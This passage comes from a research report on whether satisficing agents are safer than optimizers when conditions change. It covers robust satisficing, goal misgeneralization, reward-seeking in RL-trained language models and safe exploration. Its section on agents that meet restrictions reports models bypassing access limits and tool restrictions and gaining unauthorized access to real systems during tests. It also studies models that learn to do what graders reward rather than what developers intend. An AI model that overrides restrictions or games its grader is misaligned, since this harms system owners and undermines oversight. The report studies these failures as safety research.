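| Capped rule | Never | $p$ up to 0.077 |
| Probability rule | Never | Always |
| Robust satisficer | Never | Always |

The threshold matters at least as much here as the rule. The last three rules reject the tuned plan at the slightest risk of change under the lower threshold, but two of them still select it under the higher threshold, even when a change is nearly certain and the plan averages less than 30.

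The last two rows agree because, in some conditions, any change to a plan that increases its robustness also increases its probability of meeting the threshold, or at least doesn't lower it, as Ben-Haim proved. The agent can then maximize its chance of success without knowing any probabilities. One such condition is that the sets $\mathcal{U}(h)$ scale the possible errors correctly. The result often fails for targets with both a floor and a ceiling, because moving away from one limit means moving toward the other. It therefore offers little support for designs like Armstrong's doubly bounded satisficer. An agent that maximizes its probability of success also has the same incentive to hoard and take precautions as any other agent that follows the probability rule.

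Robustness also does not predict how far a system will drift. Ben-Haim's example is the relationship between inflation and unemployment in the United States. From 1961 to 1967, each extra percentage point of unemployment went with 0.87 points less inflation. From 1980 to 1983 the figure was 3.34, and from 1985 to 1993 it was 1.08. By his formula, an economist who can accept an estimate that is off by half can tolerate errors of 20% in the variance and covariance behind it. The relationship nearly quadrupled in strength between the first two periods, far outside that tolerance.

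### How badly does a plan miss?

Info-gap robustness depends on when a plan first misses its threshold, and ignores what happens after that. Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, proposed a measure called fragility that takes the size of the miss into account. In terms of scores, a plan's fragility is the smallest $k$ for which

$$t - E_P[U(a)] \;\leq\; k \, d(P, \hat P) \quad \text{for every distribution } P$$

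Here $\hat P$ is the distribution of conditions in the data, and $d$ measures how far the true distribution $P$ is from it. The plan may miss its target when conditions change, but by at most $k$ times that distance. The agent chooses the plan with the lowest $k$.

Adding a compromise plan that yields 85 before the change and 60 after it shows the difference. If the data contain no changes and $d$ equals $p$, the plans compare as follows at a threshold of 85.

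| Plan | Before | After | Largest $p$ it can bear | Fragility $k$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady | 80 | 80 | Misses already | Infinite |
| Compromise | 85 | 60 | 0 | 25 |
| Tuned | 100 | 20 | 0.1875 | 65 |

Info-gap theory favors the tuned plan because it can tolerate more change before missing the target, while the fragility measure favors the compromise plan because it misses by less when the change is large. The fragility measure looks safer when an agent's worst outcomes come from large changes. But both rule out the steady plan, which would be worth the most after the change. Fragility is infinite for any plan that misses the target under the original forecast, and *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) keeps this property in a newer version of the measure.

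The target must therefore be chosen carefully. Long and colleagues suggest setting it relative to the best result an optimizer could get on the existing data. In the example, where that result is 100, accepting 20% less sets the target at 80 and leads to the steady plan, while accepting 15% less sets it at 85 and leads to the compromise.

In tests, robust satisficing has outperformed optimizing for the existing data. Long and colleagues found that it did better on new data in a portfolio problem and a supply-network stocking problem. *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing* (Sim et al., 2022) reported significant improvements over its benchmarks, particularly when data were scarce. *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (Li, Xu and Zhan, 2024) found that the method's advantage over ordinary training, which minimizes the average loss on the available data, grew as samples got smaller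 or as test conditions differed more from training conditions.

Li and colleagues also compared robust satisficing with distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the worst expected loss over all distributions within a set distance of the data. The clearest advantage they report is convenience, since robust satisficing was less sensitive to its settings. A designer can also interpret a target cost more easily than a distance between probability distributions.

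### Is this worst-case optimization under another name?

The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich argues that info-gap theory is nothing new. In *A classical decision theoretic perspective on worst-case analysis* (Sniedovich, 2011), he proved that its robustness formula is a case of maximin, the classical rule of choosing the option with the best worst outcome. In his version, the agent picks an $h$, and then an adversary, Nature, picks the worst conditions in $\mathcal{U}(h)$. The agent's payoff is $h$ if the plan meets its threshold under those conditions and minus infinity if it doesn't. The plan's robustness is the largest $h$ the agent can secure.

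Ben-Haim replied in *Frequently Asked Questions about info-gap decision theory* (2010) that the two strategies can lead to different decisions. If the designer knows that $p$ is at most 0.5, the worst expected score is 60 for the tuned plan and 80 for the steady one, so an agent that maximizes its worst expected score takes the steady plan. A robust satisficer with a threshold of 85 takes the tuned plan, because the steady one can't reach 85. Ben-Haim concedes that one can always describe this choice as maximin by assuming the agent believes in a smaller range of uncertainty, but he argues that real decision makers can't adjust their beliefs just to make the worst case acceptable. They may also have no idea how large the uncertainty is, and then they can't apply maximin to the score.

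The theorem and the example are both correct because the two agents apply worst-case analysis to different things. One maximizes its worst score, and the other maximizes the range of conditions in which it succeeds. The second goal makes sense if falling short by 5 is as bad as falling short by 65, as it might be for a bridge that either holds or collapses, but it makes much less sense for a grocery chain's profits.

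*A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* also objects that the method is inherently local, because it examines conditions around the agent's best guess, which may be badly wrong. Ben-Haim answers that the sets $\mathcal{U}(h)$ usually grow without limit. They do, but the formula stops at the first failure. Suppose one plan works for every change in demand except those between 10% and 12%, while another fails for all changes above 15%. The second plan ranks higher under info-gap theory, even though the first would work for almost any large change. This is a serious weakness in an environment that may change a lot.

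The fragility measure is harder to reduce to ordinary worst-case optimization. An agent that knows an upper limit on $p$ and maximizes its worst expected score picks the tuned plan for limits below 0.25 and the steady plan for limits above that, but never the compromise. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) gives similar examples, in which the satisficing solution isn't the best worst-case choice for any size of uncertainty. Still, choosing the plan with the lowest $k$ is also an optimization, because it minimizes the worst ratio of shortfall to change.

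All these methods become robust by optimizing for robustness, so their successes don't show that optimizing less makes an agent more robust. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) also ask whether the satisficing part is justified, or whether an optimizing rule that accounts for robustness would do as well.

### Simple rules in changing markets

The best-known evidence that a crude rule can beat an optimal one comes from investing. The textbook method, mean-variance optimization, chooses the portfolio with the best trade-off between average return and variance, both of which an investor has to estimate from past returns. The 1/N rule instead puts an equal share of the money into each of $N$ assets.

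DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 14 portfolio models with the 1/N rule, which divides money equally among N assets, on seven datasets. Each model repeatedly estimated the best portfolio from a limited window of recent months and was tested on the returns that followed. None consistently beat 1/N on the Sharpe ratio (the return above the risk-free rate, divided by its standard deviation), the risk-free return an investor would consider equally good, or the amount of trading.

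The main cause was estimation error. A draft of the study, *1/N* (2006), gives the example of two assets that both return 8% a year on average, with the same volatility and a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio holds half of each. If the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9% instead of 8%, the optimizer puts 635% of the money into that asset, funded by a 535% short position in the other. With 25 assets and typical US returns, basic mean-variance optimization would need more than 3,000 months of data to beat an equal (1/N) split, but investors typically use 60 or 120.

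That calculation assumes that the market stays the same for 250 years, so the optimizer loses even without drift. Drift makes the problem worse by limiting how much relevant data an investor can collect. The models with the fewest restrictions performed worst. Models that couldn't bet against assets did much better, but they still didn't reliably beat 1/N.

Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the comparison on six of the datasets with returns up to 2023, a period that includes the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. Again, no model won on every dataset, but the optimizers did better than before, beating 1/N on the Sharpe ratio by a statistically significant margin in 19 cases, compared with 5 in the original study. Gelmini and Uberti attribute this to higher volatility, which makes optimizing more worthwhile.

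The models could also use all past data instead of only the latest 120 months. The table shows the monthly Sharpe ratios of basic mean-variance optimization after trading costs.

| Dataset | 1/N | Optimizer, latest 120 months | Optimizer, all past data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S&P 500 sectors | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| US industries | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Country indexes | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
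| Market, size and value portfolios | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 20 stock portfolios and the market | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| The same with three more factor portfolios | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

The optimizer performed better on five of the six datasets when it used older data. If drift had been its main problem, older data should have made it perform worse. Noise in the estimates seems to have mattered more than drift, at least in these markets.

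In *Homo Heuristicus*, the psychologists Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) make a more general case for simple rules, based on the trade-off between bias and variance. A simple rule is biased because it can't represent everything that matters, while a flexible one has high variance because it fits the noise in its data as well as the real pattern. Gigerenzer (2008) illustrates this with temperatures in London, where more complex curves fit the known data better but simpler ones predicted better. His other tests involve predicting which of two cities is larger, professors' salaries, and farm rents in Minnesota. They track how accuracy changes with the amount of data.

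A rough calculation shows how the rate of change affects whether a simple or a detailed model predicts better. Estimating $m$ parameters from $n$ observations adds about $m/n$ times the noise variance to a prediction's squared error. Suppose the noise variance is 100. A detailed model with ten parameters and no bias has an extra error of $1{,}000/n$, while a simple model with two parameters and a squared bias of 20 has an extra error of $20 + 200/n$. After 20 observations, the simple model's extra error is 30 and the detailed model's is 50. The two are equal at 40 observations, and after 200 theSimple model's is 21 and the detailed model's is 5. If the environment changes every 30 observations and makes the old data useless, the detailed model never has the 40 observations it needs to match the simple one.

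This is a good argument for simplicity under rapid change, but simplicity is different from satisficing. The 1/N rule is simple but has no threshold for a good-enough result, while robust satisficing has one but can require heavy computation. An optimizer can also use a simple model or restrict itself to a few options. *Optimal Portfolio Size* (2025) describes estimation error as a reason for investors to hold fewer assets than theory recommends.

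A satisficer with a detailed model makes the same estimation errors as an optimizer with that model. In the two-asset example, the investor believes the assets return 9% and 8%. A satisficer that uses these estimates and requires a 10% return must put at least 200% of its money into the first asset and bet at least 100% against the second, although the true return is 8% whatever it does. The 1/N rule avoids this mistake because it doesn't use the estimates.

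## What do trained agents and language models show when conditions shift?

The agents discussed so far follow decision rules that a designer wrote down, but a trained neural network has no such rule to inspect. Its designers choose a reward and a set of training situations, and training adjusts the network until it scores well in those situations. A change in conditions may reveal that the network learned something other than what its designers wanted.

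### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player gets past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still got through the levels competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

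This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills after a change but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. To find out what the CoinRun agent was pursuing, Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the wall at the end of the level. It kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. In another game, an agent earned reward for opening chests with keys, and the training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it couldn't use.

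The reward here was correct throughout, but the agents scored badly on it after the change, unlike in the stale food example, where the score was wrong and stayed high. Monitoring the score would reveal the problem, but an agent that has stopped learning won't respond to a low score.

Langosco and colleagues didn't compare mild with strong optimization, but a satisficer would probably have done no better. Limiting how hard an agent pursues its score doesn't help it distinguish two goals that score the same. Running right earned the full reward of 10 in training, so a satisficer with a threshold of 9 would have accepted that policy too. A quantilizer built from recordings of people playing the training levels would have a similar problem, because those people also ran right.

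More varied training helps, but a little variety isn't always enough. When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents were much more likely to go for the coin in the test. But in a maze game where the cheese was always near the upper right corner during training, the agent kept using location as a guide unless the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

### When nearly optimal isn't good enough

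Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved a result that applies more directly to satisficing. Suppose the true goal and a proxy goal call for different behavior in only a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels, and returns lie between 0 and 1. Training accepts any policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. If

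$$\alpha \leq \varepsilon$$

then at least one acceptable policy pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment. Its average loss on the true goal exceeds $\beta C$, where $\beta$ is the fraction of deployment levels in which the goals diverge and $C$ is a measure of how costly the proxy is there.

With $\alpha$ at 1%, $\varepsilon$ at 0.02 and $C$ at 0.8, such a policy loses at most 0.01 in training, but more than 0.8 if the goals diverge in every level after deployment.

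Training here accepts the same policies as a satisficer whose threshold is slightly below the best possible average. Lowering $\varepsilon$ to 0.008 would rule out any policy that loses more than 0.8 in each of the rare levels. Optimizing harder can therefore make an agent safer after a change when the reward is right. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that much longer training made the agent slightly more robust in one of their three games.

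Their main remedy changes the training objective. An adversary picks the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return, and the agent trains on those. A policy that comes within 0.02 of the best worst-case shortfall then loses at most 0.02 after any change in how often the levels occur. This method also tolerates a shortfall, but it limits the shortfall in every level instead of on average. This resembles Simon's original procedure, which required all of an action's possible outcomes to be satisfactory.

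Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of training levels in which the goals diverged. The table shows roughly how large that share had to be before ordinary training, which samples levels at random, produced the right goal.

| Game | True goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
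| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

In the first game, all the adversarial methods succeeded with a share of 1%. The most advanced one, which edited levels and was given the best possible return in each, succeeded at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. When that method had to estimate the best return from past play, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys game.

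Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the rare levels, but acknowledge that this assumption may fail in practice. If the reward is flawed there, an adversary that looks for unclaimed reward could train the agent to exploit the flaw. Their experiments compare two strong training methods, so the results are only indirect evidence about mild optimization.

### Old goals survive retraining

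Designers might hope to correct an agent after conditions change by retraining it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much of the old goal remains after retraining. They trained 12 agents to reach a particular object in a maze, such as a red cross, then trained copies of each on a second object. They tested the resulting 108 agents with 276 pairs of objects, including colors and shapes the agents had never seen.

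The agents' preferences were fairly coherent when they faced unfamiliar pairs of objects. Using a single score per object for each agent, Brown and Young could predict which of two objects the agent would choose more often for about 90% of the pairs they had held back.

The agents also kept valuing features of their first goal after the second round of training, even when the second goal lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, such as a color, the agents valued it more and learned less about what was new in the second goal. Reversing the order of training could significantly change an agent's final preferences.

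Retraining an agent after conditions change doesn't reliably remove its earlier goal. An agent that learned to run right may still tend to go right after it learns about coins. It is unknown whether a satisficer would develop a weaker tendency to pursue its first goal, because Brown and Young's agents all maximized reward.

### Randomness as insurance

The closest thing here to a test of mild against strong optimization under changed conditions comes from Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning gives an agent a bonus for keeping its choices unpredictable. The agent maximizes

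$$E\left[\sum_t R(s_t, a_t) + \alpha\, H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\right]$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the agent's choice, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over actions, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus (it isn't the fraction of levels from the previous theorem). For a finite set of actions, this is the penalized policy from the start of the report, with a base policy that picks every action equally often.

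Eysenbach and Levine trained robots to push a puck to a goal, then tested them with a barrier added. The ordinary agent had learned a single route and almost always hit the barrier, while the maximum-entropy agent had learned many and often got around it.

To see how much randomness this takes, suppose an agent chooses between a route worth 10 and one worth 9, and the first becomes blocked without the agent noticing.

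| Entropy bonus $\alpha$ | Average score before the change | Chance of success after it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (maximizer) | 10 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 9.99 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 9.73 | 27% |
| 5 | 9.55 | 45% |

A small bonus hardly helps, which agrees with Eysenbach and Levine's finding that robustness requires a relatively large one. The randomized agents also do worse than the maximizer if the change blocks the second route instead. If the change is equally likely to block either route, every agent in the table succeeds half the time on average. Randomizing improves the worst case but not the average, unless the agent can try again. When the first route is blocked, the agent with a bonus of 1 gets through within five attempts 79% of the time, while the maximizer never does.

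Eysenbach and Levine also proved that maximum-entropy training guarantees a minimum reward across a set of changed environments, and that this set is larger when the policy is more random. To get this guarantee for a particular reward, the designer has to train the agent on a more pessimistic version of that reward. The guarantee doesn't cover changes that make a previously possible result impossible, because they measure a change by the ratio of each result's old probability to its new one, which becomes infinite when the new probability is zero. A solid barrier makes some movements impossible, so the theorem doesn't cover the robot demonstration.

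A second theorem covers errors in the reward, but only if the true reward isn't much lower than the training reward. It therefore offers little protection against a rare disaster that the training reward leaves out.

### Staying close to the starting model

Language models start from a much better base than random choice. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied whether a model keeps its existing abilities if it stays close to that base while learning a new task. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on math, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. For each task they compared reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its own successful answers, with supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to copy example answers.

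Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning could reach the same performance on the new task, but supervised fine-tuning degraded abilities the model already had. Reinforcement learning left those abilities nearly unchanged, even without an explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Models forgot more when their answers on the new task moved further from the starting model's, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. In the image experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which correct answers were closest to the starting model's, and supervised fine-tuning on those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

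The reward in these experiments was either success or failure, so all correct answers scored equally, much as they would under a satisficer's threshold. The reward therefore didn't determine which successful policy the model would learn. Reinforcement learning samples its attempts from the model itself, so it tends to settle on a successful policy close to the starting model. This is evidence that it matters how a satisficer chooses among acceptable policies, and that favoring those close to a capable starting model is a good way to preserve skills.

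But the experiment compares two training methods that reach similar scores, so it is only indirect evidence about mild optimization. The old tasks also stayed the same. If a change in the world makes an old habit harmful, a method that preserves old behavior will tend to preserve that habit.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) examines that risk. In its games, a key usually works, but the agent sometimes does better by switching to a hammer. Before reinforcement learning, the models hedged, dividing their choices in roughly the same proportions as in their training text. Most successful games involve the key because it usually works, so one might expect reward to make the models slower to give it up.

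In all six training setups, when habit and evidence conflicted, the models moved toward the better choice, whichever it was. When one of every 23 decisions in the training text was a switch to the hammer, 9 of 10 runs in one setup learned to switch, and reinforcement learning closed 83% of the gap to the best possible policy. When switches were rarer than this, reinforcement learning strengthened the habit and left the models worse off than they were without it.

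The model that hedges is close to a pure imitator, so this is a fairly direct comparison of a mild policy with a more strongly optimized version of itself. The optimized version coped better with a failing key if its training had included enough failures. This result supports preparing agents for change more than it supports limiting their optimization, though the models had already been trained on this kind of change.

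### What else does varied training teach?

All this suggests training agents in many different conditions, but training also spreads traits that merely accompany success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this in a simple simulated policy, where reward depends only on an action's quality and not on a separate trait. The trait spread during training when it happened to be more common among high-quality actions and declined when it was more common among poor ones.

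Suppose 10% of a model's answers sound confident, and these earn reward 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. If each round of training increases an answer's probability in proportion to its reward, the confident share rises to 13% after one round and 76% after ten. Stopping after three rounds would keep the confident share at 23%, but the model would earn reward 55% of the time instead of 65%. Stopping early is a form of mild optimization, and here it limits an unintended trait but clearly lowers performance.

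Safety researchers worry most in this context about reward-seeking, where a model works out what its grader will reward and does that. If a training run has 20 rounds in the same environment, a trick that works only there gets as much practice as reward-seeking. If each round takes place in a different environment, each trick gets one round of practice, while reward-seeking can get 20. *Physics of RL* proposes, using a toy model of such training, that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, enough diversity lets reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at first, and the diversity required grows roughly as a power of that rarity.

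Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

A reward-seeker would be robust only in the sense that it would keep its score up. It would find the randomly placed coin because it would look for whatever earns reward, and it would sell the stale food for the same reason. The training variety that corrects goal misgeneralization could therefore worsen the harm from a flawed reward.

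How often this happens in real models is uncertain. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of OpenAI's o3 model that their grader rewarded one thing while their users or developers wanted another, and found that versions from later in training more often did what the grader rewarded. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), the blogger vigji tried the same experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Differences in the training tasks might explain the different results, but two models are too few to tell.

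The effect may also depend on the kind of variety. In CoinRun, the extra levels separated the coin from the end of the level and kept the reward the same. Language models usually train on many tasks with different graders, and doing whatever the grader rewards is one of the few strategies that work on all of them. If that difference matters, designers should add situations that distinguish the intended goal from likely proxies, and check the reward especially carefully there.

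The order of training may matter as well. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* describes three possible results of switching between training objectives:

- *Ecological generalists* have one strategy that does reasonably well on all the objectives.
- *Conditional policies* behave differently depending on which objective seems to apply.
- *Strategy churn* occurs when the model keeps replacing one strategy with another.

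Which one emerges depends on how easily the model can tell the training environments apart and how strongly training pushes it to reuse the same internal mechanisms. A conditional policy seems the riskiest in new situations, because a model that can't tell which objective applies could choose the wrong behavior and carry it out well. The post's argument is conceptual, but experiments like Brown and Young's could test it.

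### Do current agents stop when something blocks them?

An agent's environment changes slightly when a restriction blocks its obvious plan, and people would often want the agent to stop and report the problem. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude models did not do this. Some found ways to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and some used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. In other cases, Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

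More serious incidents came to light in July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that models including Claude Mythos 5 gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were supposed to be contained, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. As a result, actions that would have been harmless exercises affected real systems.

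Anthropic later concluded that the models had kept trying to solve their assigned exercises, except in some cases where they tried to stop the task. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model wasn't in a simulation, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions.

These reports show that current agents sometimes persist when they should stop. They can't show how often, because they leave out the runs where an agent met a restriction and gave up. They also don't show that maximizing caused the behavior. If a task counts only as done or not done, an agent that hasn't finished is below any useful threshold, so a satisficer has as much reason as a maximizer to look for a workaround.

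Satisficing could help if stopping to report a problem counted as good enough. Suppose finishing the task is worth 1, stopping to report the problem is worth 0.6, and a satisficer accepts any option with an expected value of at least 0.5. A workaround has an 80% chance of finishing the task and is worth nothing if it fails. An optimizer would try the workaround, which has an expected value of 0.8, while a satisficer could stop and report the problem.

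| Rule | Choice |
| --- | --- |
| Maximizer | Workaround (0.8 against 0.6) |
| Threshold rule | Either one |
| Capped rule | Report (0.5 against 0.4) |
| Probability rule | Report (certain to reach 0.5) |

The threshold rule still permits the workaround, so the agent also needs a tie-breaker that favors reporting. A maximizer would also report if the designers valued a report at 0.9. Much of the protection comes from giving credit for stopping, which designers can do with any of these rules.

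A quantilizer's restraint would again depend on its base distribution, in this case on how often human workers get around such restrictions.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies trained a satisficer and a maximizer on the same flawed reward, changed the environment and then measured the harm each did. Carey's quantilizers and the aspiration-based Q-learning agents were tested only in fixed environments. Eysenbach and Levine changed the environment but measured success at the intended task, so their robot test provides little evidence about damage that the reward doesn't account for.

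A first comparison could use small games like CoinRun, which take little compute to run. Researchers would need to record both the proxy score and the true value, because the proxy score can stay high while the true value collapses. They would also need to test several kinds of change, since a randomized agent might do better when a barrier appears, while a quantilizer might do better when an exploit becomes rewarding.

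The agents should also have similar true value before the change. Suppose a maximizer's true value falls from 90 to 50 while a satisficer's falls from 60 to 45. The satisficer has lost less, but anyone relying on it was worse off both before and after the change. If the agents can't be matched, researchers would have to report the levels as well as the losses, and repeat the comparison across a range of thresholds to check that the result doesn't depend on one convenient choice.

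## Could an optimizer that expects change be just as safe?

Most of the optimizers that did badly in the earlier comparisons assumed the world would stay the same. A critic of satisficing can argue that this assumption was their only real mistake. If so, nobody needs a new decision rule, because a maximizer with sensible beliefs about change would already choose the robust option.

The critic can add that satisficers are also maximizers. The capped rule, the probability rule and info-gap robustness all maximize something, and even the threshold rule maximizes utility if every acceptable action is assigned a utility of 1 and every other action 0. But relabeling the rules doesn't help a designer predict how an agent will behave when its beliefs or its score are wrong.

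### When expecting change is enough

The objection is partly right, because by definition no agent can have a higher expected true value than a maximizer whose probabilities are right and whose score is the true value $U^*$. Any advantage a satisficer has must therefore come from an error in the maximizer's beliefs or score, or from the computation needed to find the best option, which was Simon's original concern.

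In the earlier example, the steady plan always scores 80, while the tuned plan scores 100 before a change and 20 after it. A maximizer that correctly puts the chance of a change at 30% chooses the steady plan without needing a threshold. It can still go wrong in three ways.

- **Its model is wrong.** If the maximizer thinks the chance is 10% and it is really 90%, it expects 92 from the tuned plan and gets an average of 28. A satisficer with the same belief and a threshold of 75 accepts both plans, so it averages 54 if it picks at random. With a threshold of 85, it does as badly as the maximizer.
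- **Its proxy is wrong.** Better forecasts then make things worse. A grocery agent that foresaw the rival's closure could sign contracts for nearly expired food in advance.
- **It never considered the change.** Bayes' rule multiplies a hypothesis's prior probability by how well it fits the data, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there. Adding "something else happens" to the list doesn't help much, because the agent still needs to know what each plan would be worth in that case.

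### Curiosity and destruction

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that it is dangerous to guarantee that an agent will learn any environment it is placed in. A designer who worries about wrong models might ask for this guarantee.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let $V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$ be the expected future reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after the history $h_{<t}$, with later rewards discounted and the total rescaled so that its maximum is 1. Let $V^*_\nu(h_{<t})$ be the highest value any policy could achieve from that point. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment,

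$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

*Weak* asymptotic optimality requires only the average of this gap over time to vanish. The computable environments include ones that change and ones with traps. Much of reinforcement learning theory excludes traps by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other, and so recover from any mistake. Asymptotic optimality compares the agent with the best policy from its current position, so even an agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal if nothing could get it out.

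The theorem needs one assumption, called No Heaven, which is that the true environment never offers near-maximal reward forever. The argument for the strong version then goes as follows:

1. Suppose a situation keeps recurring, and the agent tries some course of action in it only five times.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the true one until the sixth try, after which it pays the maximum reward forever.
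3. The agent never makes a sixth try, so it can't tell the environments apart and behaves the same way in both.
4. In the second environment, it keeps passing up a value of 1 for something lower. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal there.
5. An agent with the guarantee must therefore try every computable course of action in every recognizable recurring situation infinitely often.
6. If one of these has at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving $n$ separate tries is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which shrinks to zero.

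The agent can avoid destruction only if destruction becomes inaccessible, meaning it never again has a recognizable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation because an advanced agent would have to lose most of its abilities, just as a person in that position couldn't even have access to a pen.

The same proof works for any event, including harm to other people. If the event is "the grocery agent poisons a customer," an asymptotically optimal agent eventually causes it or becomes unable to cause it. The bandit learner had a mild version of this problem when it kept checking a neglected arm in case the arm had improved.

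The theorem gives no timescale for disaster. An agent that tries a risky action only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes 20 tries in a million steps. If each try has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it has an 82% chance of surviving all 20.

### Is giving up optimality what makes an agent safer?

A maximizer doesn't have to be asymptotically optimal. An ideal Bayesian agent, which maximizes expected reward over its beliefs, may decide that further exploration isn't worthwhile. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, the discount factor is 0.9 and one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent believes there is a 50% chance that this action will never give a reward.

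At the start, trying the second action once has an expected value of about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for ignoring it, so the agent should explore. If the action still gives no reward at step 100, the probability that it never will is at least 102/103. Another try then has an expected value of at most about 0.46, so the agent stops.

This supports the critic, because the agent stops exploring without any threshold. But because it no longer explores, it gets only half the reward it could for the rest of its life if the second action starts giving reward at step 150. Its prior determines when it stops, and an agent that wrongly believes a fatal action is harmless may still try it.

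For exploration, the important choice is whether to give up the *guarantee* of optimality in every environment. Maximizers and satisficers can both give it up, but some satisficers don't. Gilboa and Schmeidler's satisficer, for example, has to keep trying every option because its threshold keeps jumping above its best average. If one option could destroy it, it would probably try that option eventually and be destroyed.

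Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor such as a human expert. Mentee normally maximizes expected reward under its current beliefs. It sometimes lets the mentor choose instead, more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's choices. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability that it defers shrinks to zero. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor.

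Mentee's test environment was a ten-by-ten grid with reward dispensers and traps. An agent that fell into a trap lost 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7% of steps and outperformed the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

Mentee is a maximizer throughout, so its safety comes from the mentor, not from a modest goal. However, only its exploration is safe. It could still enter a trap because it wrongly predicts a reward there, and it would pursue a flawed proxy like any other maximizer.

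A later paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), gives a stronger guarantee in a narrower setting. Its agent can apply what it learns in one state to similar states. The paper proves that the agent's regret and the number of questions it asks can both grow more slowly than time, even when some mistakes are irreversible. The setting is a Markov decision process, so the result covers a change in the rules only if that change is part of the state.

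### Planning for the worst plausible world

An agent can also be cautious about its own plans. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that keeps its most likely models of the world, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a threshold $\beta$. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case value over those models. It lets a mentor choose instead if it guesses that the mentor could do sufficiently better than this worst case, or if every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

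Their main safety theorem covers events that have never happened. For any such event $E$ that isn't too complex to detect, the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause it is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

Here $w_E$ is the initial probability of a twin model that matches the true world until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever. As with the twin hypotheses about trusted people, the data can't rule out this model until $E$ happens. If the agent considers the twin, any plan that causes $E$ has a worst case of zero. The proof of the curiosity theorem also uses a twin model, but one that gives maximum reward instead of zero.

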